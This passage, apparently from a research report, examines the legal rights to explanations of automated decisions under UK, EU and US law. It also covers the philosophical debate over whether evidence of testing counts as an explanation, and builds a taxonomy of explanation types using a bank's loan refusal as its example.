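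The ICO has not replaced the 2020 guidance, which is still listed on its *Artificial intelligence* page. The closest thing to a successor is draft guidance on automated decision-making, on which the ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May. The draft's chapters on safeguards and people's rights do not use the six types. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

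The code would have more force than the present guidance. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write one. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance in the summer of 2026 and the code in 2027. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, 2026).

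### What a person can demand in Britain

The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people specific rights when a decision is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a loan. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), part of the draft guidance, identifies three occasions on which the organisation owes them information:

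1. When it collects their data, Articles 13 and 14 require it to disclose that it makes automated decisions. It must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for them.
2. When they ask, Article 15 entitles them to the same information. The ICO adds that the reply should cover automated decisions the organisation has already made about them.
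3. When it makes the decision, the new Article 22C requires it to give them information about that decision. It must also let them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The third duty comes closest to requiring an outcome-based explanation. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. She could then point out that a debt on her record belongs to someone else.

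In the ICO's guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects organisations to do to comply. An organisation must explain how it reached the decision and what the decision means for the person. It should also say which factors contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the decision. Together, these cover the rationale explanation, parts of the data and impact explanations, and the part of the responsibility explanation about human review.

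The draft contains nothing comparable for safety and performance. It does advise organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, because frequent changes may mean the system works badly. An applicant would have good reason to want that figure, but the ICO does not say that organisations have to give it to her.

These rights do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A professional reviews the stroke software's reading of a scan, so the treatment decision is not solely automated, and the patient has no right under Article 22C to know why the software flagged her. Human oversight therefore gives her some assurance but removes her legal claim to reasons. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data. The 2020 guidance recommends explaining decisions that AI only supports, but it is voluntary, which matters most for these decisions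 because Article 22C does not cover them.

Much depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Arnold & Porter, the draft requires active review before a decision takes effect, and a token sign-off is not enough. The regulator's research on recruitment found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates. Several did not realise or admit they were doing this, and did not tell applicants about the rights this gave them.

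### The refused phone contract

The EU's GDPR contains the same duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU Court of Justice interpreted this duty in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the company had reached this result, and it withheld much of the answer, citing trade secrets.

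The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That explanation is a counterfactual, one of the two kinds of causal reason.

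The Court held that a company can't refuse to disclose information merely by declaring its method a trade secret, but the person doesn't automatically get to see everything. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may have. National law can't require that trade secrets always take priority.

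The judgment does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. Its reasoning also covers only what someone needs to understand and contest a result. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applicants, and 300 of them would have repaid the loan. The lender could tell all 1,000 clearly and truthfully which facts lowered their scores. The 300 would still not learn that three in ten rejections were mistakes, and knowing this might persuade them to ask for a review.

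European data protection authorities came close to this point in guidelines they adopted in 2018. In one example, a lender tells applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods to make sure they remain fair, effective and unbiased. The guidelines present this as an example of good practice. The statement is assurance information, but it doesn't include the results of the tests.

Enforcement so far has dealt with other failings. *Automated Decision-Making*, from National Law Review, describes a heavy fine on an online platform that deactivated people's accounts when its system flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings. No human assessed the cases, and the authority also found the company had not been transparent enough. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the company can appeal. This appears to be the €825 million fine against Uber that Rijo (2026) reports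 in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human is involved in the decision. When an organisation makes a decision about someone using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, Article 86 lets that person demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

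Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III to the Act, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, education and policing. Medical devices such as stroke software are classed as high-risk under a different provision, so Article 86 does not apply to them unless they also fall under an Annex III heading, such as the triage of emergency patients. Nor does it apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

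It is unclear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers. A rejected applicant could argue that a system's listing in Annex III is enough, but it is safer to assume that the right can be used from December 2027.

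Even then, it may not cover software already in use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule applies to public authorities. Two applicants rejected on the same day could therefore have different rights because one employer bought its software earlier.

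Article 86 also does not mention testing. An employer could comply by saying that software ranked the applicant 60th of 200, mainly for lack of experience, and that a manager interviewed only the top 20, without saying whether the ranking predicts who does the job well.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of AI decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must notify her within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rules apply whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

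The reasons can give very little detail, though. The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. She learns which fact mattered, but not how long she would need to live there to do better next time.

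If the lender relied on a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. She also receives the credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it. The notice required by the first law must name the federal agency that supervises the lender, so she knows where to complain.

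American law requires a lender whose scoring system uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor to develop and validate the system by accepted statistical methods, and to revalidate it periodically. The applicant does not receive the results. If an outdated model wrongly rejected her and many others, her notice would look the same as if the model were sound.

### What only the regulator sees

The table sets out what a person can demand under these laws. The data protection column assumes a fully automated decision with significant effects.

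| Type | UK and EU data protection law | Article 86 | US credit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The logic involved and how it led to the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| Responsibility | Who controls the data; a human review | Nothing specific | The lender's name and its supervising agency |
| Data | A copy of one's personal data, and their source | Nothing specific | The credit report, if the lender used one |
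| Fairness | No test results | No test results | A notice that discrimination is illegal, but no test results |
| Safety and performance | No test results | No test results | No test results |
| Impact | Significance and likely consequences | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Evidence often exists for the two types of explanation that lack test results, but the law requires organisations to share it with regulators, auditors or the users of a system rather than with the people it makes decisions about. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks of an automated system that makes significant decisions about people. It must show this assessment to the data protection authority on demand, but has no general duty to publish it. The maker of a medical device shows its technical file to the body that audits it. Under the EU AI Act, the makers of high-risk systems will have to keep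 test reports for the authorities and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for the organisation that uses it. For example, an employer will receive the accuracy figure for its recruitment software, but job applicants will not.

A regulator can compare test reports from many companies and has the expertise to notice that a study left out the difficult cases. It can also examine trade secrets without revealing them to competitors. The drawback of this arrangement is that the applicant has to trust the regulator to read the file. If it doesn't, the file does nothing to protect her, and she has no way of finding out.

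Some of the evidence will become public. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of most Annex III systems to put their instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration. A journalist or a charity could look up the accuracy figure there, as the BritainThinks participants had hoped experts would do with British records.

In Britain, someone who wants to see an AI system's test results often has a better chance under freedom of information law than under any right to an explanation. Anyone can ask a hospital, a council or a government department for the documents it holds, even if no algorithm has made a decision about them. The law does not cover private lenders or employers, and public bodies can refuse requests on several grounds, including harm to commercial interests or crime prevention.

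## Whether evidence of testing counts as an explanation

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her only, and truthfully, that independent testers found its AI decision system fair and accurate. This gives her some assurance about the system but doesn't tell her what caused the refusal. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank has explained anything. They disagree partly about what "explanation" means and partly about what the bank owes her.

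Under the definition in Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), the bank has not explained the refusal, because it would have to identify something that made a difference to the refusal, and the testing made none. But Taylor also doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people have good reason to want, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead. Evidence of testing could therefore be the better thing to ask for, even if it is not an explanation.

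### Explanations as evidence of fairness

Bank of America once refused a credit card to a Californian with a credit score of 820 out of a possible 850. The bank relied partly on a second score, which another company had calculated with a neural network. He asked that company how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that someone in this position mainly wants to know whether the refusal was fair, and that explanations matter because they are evidence of whether it was.

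The argument needs a standard of fairness, and Leben takes one from liberal egalitarian philosophy. Under this standard, an institution may treat two people differently only because of things that were plausibly under their control. A bank can then use two kinds of counterfactual to show that a refusal was fair.

- Positive evidence is a change within the applicant's power that would have won approval, such as paying off $2,000 of debt. The evidence is weaker if she would have had to pay off $5,000 and change careers.
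- Negative evidence is that changing something irrelevant, such as her sex, would not have won approval.

Other common explanations do less well by this standard. If the bank says her income was the biggest factor against her, she still doesn't know what income would have been enough. Advice on how to qualify next time would be kind, but Leben thinks a bank that has decided fairly does not owe it to her. The burden is on the bank to show her that its decision was fair, because refusing credit can cut a person off from things everyone needs, such as housing.

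Leben ran no experiments, calls the psychological part of the argument speculative, and relies on other people's studies for support. In one, participants read about Anna, who chose one of two envelopes, got the harder sum and lost a prize. When they completed the sentence "Things would have been better for Anna, if...", most changed her choice of envelope rather than her arithmetic. This suggests that people think first of what a person could have controlled, but Anna had not asked anyone for an explanation. In experiments on automated decisions, people's judgements of fairness depended on whether the facts used were voluntary and relevant, though opinions varied widely. Leben adds that some participants may have confused explainability with reliability and accuracy. This may also mean that some people who ask for an explanation want to hear about testing.

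If explanations matter because they are evidence of fairness, other evidence could take their place. Leben does not draw this conclusion, and treats the two counterfactuals as necessary for a good explanation. But the argument doesn't establish that they are needed to show fairness. An ombudsman who reread the woman's file and confirmed the refusal would give her good evidence that it was fair, without mentioning a counterfactual.

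The bank's statement is much weaker evidence, because the bank sends the same statement to everyone it refuses, including anyone it has treated unfairly. She can infer that this bank is more likely to treat applicants fairly than one that tests nothing, but not that her own refusal was fair. Many fairness tests also compare groups, whereas Leben is concerned with individuals. A bank could approve men and women at the same rate and still treat some men and some women unfairly.

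It could do better by running her application again with her sex changed and telling her the result. This would test her own case and rule out one possible cause of the refusal. Changing a single entry on the form isn't enough if the model can infer her sex from a career break. Leben cites a stricter definition by Kusner and colleagues, which requires the tester to also change whatever depends on the attribute. Critics object that nobody can vary race in this way while keeping the rest of a person the same. Leben replies that testers can vary the features that best predict race, which still provides evidence that race played no significant part.

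### Justification in place of explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. That motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

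Babic and colleagues argue that explanation software is meant to give motivating reasons but cannot. One popular method, LIME, takes a refused applicant, constructs a simple formula that would also have refused him, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The next applicant's formula may have different weights, because each formula approximates the model only for cases close to the one it was built for. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. They would rather have institutions give normative reasons, which people can work out and defend without knowing what happened inside the model.

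Babic and colleagues argue that courts and medicine already work this way. An American appeal court examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not normally try to discover what really moved the judge. Doctors recommend paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. People would trust a perfectly transparent program for allocating organs less once they understood that it penalised patients who drove red sports cars. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model can deserve trust without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable. They think decision subjects need a right to a justification, and they explicitly include decisions about loans and hiring.

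The bank's statement also falls short under this argument, because it doesn't say what the system predicts, what the testers meant by "fair", or why such a prediction is a good enough ground for refusing a loan. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 kidney patients. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 are healthier black patients in their twenties, including Tom, who is 57th. To justify Tom's place, someone would have to discuss need, the chance of a successful transplant, expected years of life and the role of race, and a report that the software was accurate would not be enough.

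They admit that institutions can invent justifications or use them to placate people, but they reply that an institution that has to state its grounds gives others something to challenge. The bank has told the woman very little that she could challenge.

The comparisons with medicine and the courts also have limits. Someone who takes paracetamol can feel whether it works, whereas a refused applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. Motivating reasons also matter for other cases, even when a decision is justified. Suppose the software refused her because of her postcode, and the bank justifies the refusal by her debts. Her debts may be sufficient grounds, but the software will also refuse her neighbour, who has none. The bank could discover this without looking inside the model by comparing results across postcodes, but only if someone thought to do so.

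### Why reasons may be indispensable

Some philosophers think reliability is enough by itself. Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* sets out their case and replies to it. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor is justified in believing the output of a process that is usually right. They require more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan adds that testers can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes. London warns that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can leave patients undiagnosed.

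Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate system may not produce accurate decisions. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was itself right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

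Explanations would not necessarily help. Most studies Buijsman cites found little or no improvement when people saw which features mattered or what would have changed the result. Buijsman interprets this as a sign that these methods fail to make people understand the system, so the studies are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. In a few experiments, explanations designed to make answers easier to check did reduce over-reliance. This part of the case for explanations therefore depends largely on better explanations than those now in common use.

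The argument from contestability is more direct. The woman may agree with every fact the bank used and still think it reasoned badly from them, but she can't argue against reasoning she hasn't seen. According to Buijsman, information about a system's goals, performance, biases and human oversight lets people protest against its use but doesn't equip them to challenge an individual decision.

Still, Buijsman would allow opaque systems as long as someone can explain the final decision. One example is a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines all the others without the software's help, so a person can explain every rejection. If the bank worked this way, evidence of testing would be enough for the approvals, which hardly anyone wants to contest, and an employee would give the woman reasons for the refusal.

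In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the interests of the person affected. From 2009, officials in Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to identify weak teachers, and the teachers they fired could not find anyone to explain why. A colleague, Sarah Bax, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh says such people lack the means of informed self-advocacy, which covers presenting their interests to those in charge, planning their conduct around the rules, and holding decision-makers accountable for mistakes.

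For this interest to support a right, explanations must protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh argues that explanations meet this test when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it, and that such institutions owe both causal and normative explanations of how they apply their rules. Vredenburgh agrees with Babic and colleagues that people need normative reasons but denies that these are enough. A statement that the system is fair and accurate would not help the woman correct her file or prepare a better application.

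In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Feasibility is the hardest problem for the bank's customers. If nobody can faithfully explain a large model, a strict right to causal reasons would effectively ban the bank from using such models to refuse people.

### Different explanations for different questions

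In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) distinguishes four types of explanation and rejects the assumption that there is only one. The last column of the table applies the four types to the loan.

| Type | What it covers | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanism behind one output | Which entries in her file took her score below the threshold |
| Explication | Making an output understandable to a particular person | The same reasons in plain words, compared with an application it approved |
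| Expectation | General regularities in a model's behaviour, including guarantees of robustness | How often the system is wrong, and about whom |
| Role | Whether the model is suitable for its place in society | Why the bank may use it for loans, and who can overrule it |

On this account, the bank has given her some explanation, a little of the Expectation type and perhaps some of the Role type. But if she asked why it refused her, it has answered a different question. Yao insists that no type replaces another. If someone receives the wrong medicine, establishing that a doctor prescribed it is not enough, because the doctor may have misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument. The doctor's qualification is the right answer if the question is whether the prescriber was entitled to prescribe at all.

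Yao also makes pluralism less permissive than it looks by requiring that an explanation identify something that someone could change to get a different result. A bare statement that the system passed its tests does not do this, but if the bank disclosed that the system wrongly refuses one in five self-employed applicants, a regulator would know where to intervene. Test results can therefore be explanations by this standard, but only if they are detailed enough to act on.

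A bank could answer whichever question suits it and claim to have given an explanation. Yao gives each type of explanation its own name partly to prevent this.

### A wrong decision, and a correct one she cannot change

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time but wrong about this woman, who would have repaid the loan. The bank's statement is still true. On Leben's view, the refusal may even have been fair, since a system that uses only factors under her control can still mispredict. But positive evidence would expose some mistakes. If the bank told her it would have approved the loan if she had paid off a £5,000 debt, and she had no such debt, she would know that her file was wrong.

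Babic and colleagues could defend the process that refused the woman, much as one can defend a fair trial that convicts an innocent person. The outcome is harder to defend, and they leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the outcome or both. They suggest that for many decisions people should be able to apply for a justification, as they would for an appeal. Yao would ask for a Diagnostic explanation, as in the case of the wrong medicine. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in this case, because the woman is the person most likely to notice an error about herself and has the most reason to pursue it.

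It doesn't quite prove that she needs reasons, though, because a competent reviewer could overturn the refusal without telling her anything about its causes. But review is a realistic substitute only if reviewers can find mistakes well enough when the software gives them no reasons either, and the experiments with recruiters and hotel reviews are discouraging.

Sometimes a decision is correct and the person can't change the facts behind it, as when a kidney patient is low in the queue because antibodies in his blood make rejection likely. Several of the British jurors thought an explanation would be of little use to such a patient. Taylor disagrees, arguing that someone who knows their insurer rejected a request because of a pre-existing condition can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Babic and colleagues add that giving people a morally sensible account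 of why they were refused care shows them respect, even if it changes nothing. The account they have in mind is a justification, but it would be hard to justify the kidney patient's place in the queue without mentioning the antibodies.

Nobody controls their antibodies, so applying Leben's standard for fair lending here would have the odd result of making the patient's low place unfair. Leben allows for a broader standard under which an institution may use facts that are relevant to the purpose of the decision. The hospital would then have to validate that the antibodies predict rejection, so evidence of testing would supply much of the evidence of fairness. But under the broader standard, a bank could also defend using the education of an applicant's parents if it predicted repayment. Leben considers this unfair because the applicant can't control it.

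Someone who knows only that a system is fair and accurate can't tell whether it made a mistake in her case. So even a person who can't change anything has some reason to want to know what caused a decision, or to have it independently reviewed.

### Purposes and causes in the driving experiments

These philosophers make claims about what people value. The best experimental evidence on this among the works discussed here comes from autonomous driving. In the experiments by Gyevnar and colleagues, one group watched short animated clips and explained how the situation had influenced a car (mechanistic), why it had acted as it did to reach its goal (purpose-based), or what would have made it act differently (counterfactual). A second group rated how complete, detailed and satisfying 986 of these explanations were.

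Mechanistic and purpose-based prompts produced slightly better-rated explanations than counterfactual prompts, by 0.10 and 0.09 in the statistical model. The type of prompt had even less effect on whether an explanation helped raters judge when to trust the car. Whichever prompt was used, the strongest predictor of high ratings was how much raters thought the explanation mentioned the car's goals or intentions. It made no detectable difference whether the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car or one with a human driver.

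The low ratings for counterfactuals count against Leben's argument but do not refute it. The raters were watching a car and had not been refused anything. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people found counterfactuals more satisfying than mechanistic explanations. One of these experiments concerned a simple program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, which is closer to a decision about a person.

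People could also prefer explanations that give a purpose partly because they want the decision justified. One of the best-rated explanations was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe, which gives both the car's apparent goal and a good reason for pursuing it. To tell whether people want the purpose or the justification, researchers would need to test explanations that give a bad purpose, such as saving ten seconds by putting pedestrians at risk. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that someone refused credit might likewise expect to hear about the bank's financial goals. Hearing about them could satisfy her curiosity without persuading her that the refusal was right.

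The raters had no assurance information to compare with these explanations. They were also all American, and they rated how good an explanation seemed, not whether it helped them predict what the car would do. Another experiment could add a statement that the car had stopped in time in 9,990 out of 10,000 similar tests. Some participants would watch the clip as before, while others would imagine that they were the pedestrian or that the car had hit them. People might value the test result before an accident and an explanation of the causes afterwards.

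### What turns on the word

Where a law gives people a right to an "explanation", how much an organisation must disclose depends on how that word is defined. If evidence of testing counts, the bank might meet its duty with the sentence it sent. If only causal reasons count, it can give a full explanation without disclosing its error rates. The same ambiguity affects surveys about whether people want explanations.

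Some of the disagreement is over the word "explanation." Taylor and Yao can agree that the bank has told the woman something about the system but nothing about what led it to refuse her. Data scientists at the ICO's roundtables made a compatible point when they said that a list of causes doesn't justify a decision.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the bank may refuse her at all if it can show its system is reliable and fair but cannot say what produced the result. Babic and colleagues would allow it, provided the bank can defend the refusal on moral grounds. Leben would require counterfactuals about her own application, which the bank may be able to get by rerunning the model, without understanding how it works. Buijsman would have a person make and explain the refusal, and Vredenburgh would entitle her to the causes as well as the justification. Further experiments could show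 whether reasons help people find and correct more mistakes than an independent review does, but not what the bank owes someone whose refusal was correct.

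## How to construct a taxonomy of explanation types

Researchers can study what people want to know about AI decisions without deciding what counts as an "explanation", but they need to distinguish different kinds of information. The BritainThinks categories and the ICO's six types did not always distinguish them. A taxonomy is a classification with stated dimensions and rules for placing each item. Information systems researchers have developed a procedure for constructing one.

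### The standard procedure

The procedure comes from Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann's *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013). They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, found no stated method in 30, and judged that nearly a third of the 73 relied on intuition.

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy T as a set of dimensions, each of which is a set of at least two characteristics:

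T = {D₁, …, Dₙ}, where Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, …, Cᵢₖ} and k ≥ 2

The number of characteristics, k, can differ between dimensions, but every object must have exactly one characteristic on each dimension. Suppose one dimension for medical scans is who read the scan, and its characteristics are "software" and "doctor". This dimension breaks the rule because a scan that both of them read has two characteristics, and a scan that nobody read has none. Adding "both" and "neither" would fix it.

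The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Decide who will use the taxonomy and for what purpose. Every characteristic has to follow from that purpose. To sort computers for buyers who want speed, a researcher would look at processors and memory. For buyers who care about how they will use the machine, the researcher would look at the user interface instead.
2. Choose the conditions for stopping.
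3. Work upward or downward. Working upward means collecting real objects, noting how they differ and grouping the differences into dimensions. Working downward means thinking of a dimension that ought to matter and then looking for objects with each of its characteristics.
4. Check the stopping conditions. If any of them fails, return to step 3 and work in either direction.

Some stopping conditions are easy to check. The researcher must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, every characteristic must have at least one object, and the last round must not have added, merged or split anything. Others require judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is small enough to use, detailed enough to tell objects apart, and easy to extend.

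Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on mobile applications. They began with voice calls, messaging and mobile television, which gave them two dimensions: whether people use the application in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. After examining five more applications, they added a dimension for payments. In the third round they worked downward, from concepts to examples, and distinguished public applications from those restricted to certain people, such as a company's staff. Two further rounds added three dimensions. In the sixth round they examined three new applications, found that all fitted, and stopped with seven dimensions.

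Three applications are too few for a strong final test, and a researcher who picks familiar objects can meet this condition too easily. The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, but the example has only 15 applications, so most combinations are empty. Nickerson and colleagues ask whether an empty combination could be a useful new application, such as one in which older people report on their health to a private group of friends. They don't claim that their procedure finds the best taxonomy, and they think the only sure sign that a taxonomy is useful is that other people use it.

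### What existing schemes sort on

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Adoption and Advocacy* (Ridley, 2022) sorts explanations by what supports them. A proof traces the path from the data to the decision, which is usually possible only for simple systems such as decision trees. A validation confirms that the system is right, for example by testing it or reproducing its results. An authorization comes from a third party, such as an auditor, a regulator or a professional body.

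This scheme gives testing and approval a clear place, but it puts causal reasons in the same class as test results. In an earlier version, published by the Association of Research Libraries (2019), validations include finding the factors that most influenced a prediction. "Your debts lowered your score" and "the software is wrong 8% of the time" would both be validations. If most people in a survey asked for validations, the researchers could not tell whether those people wanted causal reasons or test results.

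The boundary between validations and authorizations is also unclear. Corroboration by a third party counts as validation, but the Association of Research Libraries version lists third-party audits under authorizations. None of the four examples of validation Ridley discusses in 2022 is an error rate. Ridley has since called, in *Explainable AI*, for performance figures from real use, presented as simply as a nutrition label.

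Another approach is to sort explanations by the information they require. An ontology, in computer science, is a set of categories and relations that software can process. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2023) covers 15 types of explanation and lists what a developer needs to produce each one. For example, a contrastive explanation needs the facts that led to one result and those that would have led to another, while a scientific explanation needs evidence from research.

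Six of the 15 explanation types in *Explanation Ontology* have the same names as the ICO's, including "safety and performance". The conditions for a safety and performance explanation mention the system's design plans and the records that developers used to train or test it, but not test results. A bank could apparently meet them by publishing its system's design plans without saying how often the software is wrong. Every type must also relate to a recommendation the system has already made, so the scheme has no obvious place for telling a patient beforehand that a regulator has approved the system. The paper applies the scheme to five uses of AI, including approving credit and predicting medical costs, and none of them produces a safety and performance explanation.

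The project's online catalogue, Tetherless World's *Explanation Types*, gives the same formal rule, about the user's situation or experience, for six types of explanation: everyday, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance. This looks like a copying error, but software that applied the rules as printed could not distinguish a safety explanation from an everyday one.

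*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the ontology to answer people's questions. A language model first identifies which type of explanation a question calls for. Other software then analyses the prediction, and a language model turns the results into ordinary prose. The system supports five types (case-based, contrastive, counterfactual, data and rationale), none of which covers testing or safety. An earlier system that Chari and colleagues compare it with did cover performance. A language model wrote the practice questions and the researchers checked them, so the questions are not evidence of what people ask.

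In the MetaExplainer paper, one example question is why the model predicted that a 55-year-old man has diabetes, although the data set contains only women. MetaExplainer answers that no record fully matches him and gives two rules based on body mass index, one of which would predict that he does not have diabetes. The answer omits the fact that the data include no men, which he would need to know before relying on any prediction.

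Chari and colleagues also recruited 20 students and researchers to rate the system. When asked to rate the statement that they were confident the system worked well, only a third of those who answered were neutral or better. More explanations of the five supported types would not have given them evidence about how well it worked.

*How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027; preprint November 2026) sorts explanation needs by the part of the software they concern. Thirteen employees of a German company read step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two products, Microsoft Teams and a program for designing electrical grids, and wrote down whatever they wanted explained. Two researchers identified 153 needs and sorted them into five categories from an earlier study of everyday software.

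| Category | Needs |
|---|---|
| System behaviour | 67 |
| Interaction (how to do something) | 52 |
| Domain knowledge (the meaning of terms) | 23 |
| Privacy and security | 10 |
| User interface | 1 |

If an employee had asked whether anyone had checked the grid program's calculations, the question would probably have gone under system behaviour, along with questions about what the program does next, so we cannot tell from the counts how many people asked about testing. Participants had also learned the five categories beforehand, which may have led them to think of needs that fitted. The scheme may still suit its original purpose, since neither product was making decisions about the participants.

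The next table shows where three items would go in each scheme.

| Scheme | The feature that lowered her score | The error rate for people like her | A regulator's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, validations and authorizations | Validation, or proof if the system is simple | Validation | Authorization |
| The ontology's 15 types | Rationale | Safety and performance | No clear place |
| MetaExplainer's five types | Rationale | No place | No place |
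| Five software categories | System behaviour | System behaviour, at a stretch | No place |

None of the four schemes gives each item a clear place of its own.

### Twelve items on four dimensions

The taxonomy below is an untested illustration made for this text. It is meant for researchers who write surveys for people subject to AI decisions, to keep a single option from covering several things that respondents might want separately.

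Suppose a bank's software has refused a self-employed woman a loan. A researcher building a taxonomy from the bottom up could start with four things the bank might tell her: which feature lowered her score, how often the software is wrong about people like her, that a regulator has given the software its required approval, and who reviewed the refusal. These differ in what they are about and which question they answer.

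Working downward adds two more dimensions. The first is what supports the information, since a claim about accuracy may rest only on the bank's word. The second, suggested by the ICO's list of purposes, is what the person receiving the information can do with it.

Each dimension needs rules that two people could apply in the same way.

An item's subject is the decision, the system or the organisation. It is the decision if the item applies specifically to the applicant's application. Otherwise, it is the system if the item describes the software, and the organisation if the item describes the bank's staff or procedures.

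Explanations can be classified by the question they answer. "Why?" covers anything that contributed to the result. "Can I rely on it?" covers evidence of whether the software's results are right or fair. "Who is accountable?" covers who can review or change a decision, and how well they do so.

**What backs it.** The choices are the bank's word, a test result (or another measured figure) and an outside body.

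Each item of information can be classified by what an applicant can do with it after a bank refuses her. She can *change* something if the item names a change that would have led to approval. She can *contest* the refusal if the item includes a fact about her that she can dispute, or names a person or procedure for getting a review. If neither applies, she can only *judge* how far to trust the bank and its software.

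| Item | About | Question | Backing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debt that lowered her score most | Decision | Why? | Bank's word | Contest |
| How much less debt would have led to approval | Decision | Why? | Bank's word | Change |
| The entries in her credit file that the software used | Decision | Why? | Bank's word | Contest |
| The result when the bank reran her application as a man's | Decision | Rely? | Test result | Judge |
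| A statement that the software is accurate | System | Rely? | Bank's word | Judge |
| The error rate for self-employed applicants in the bank's own test | System | Rely? | Test result | Judge |
| The regulator's approval | System | Rely? | Outside body | Judge |
| The name of the employee who reviewed the refusal | Decision | Accountable? | Bank's word | Contest |
| How to ask for another review | Organisation | Accountable? | Bank's word | Contest |
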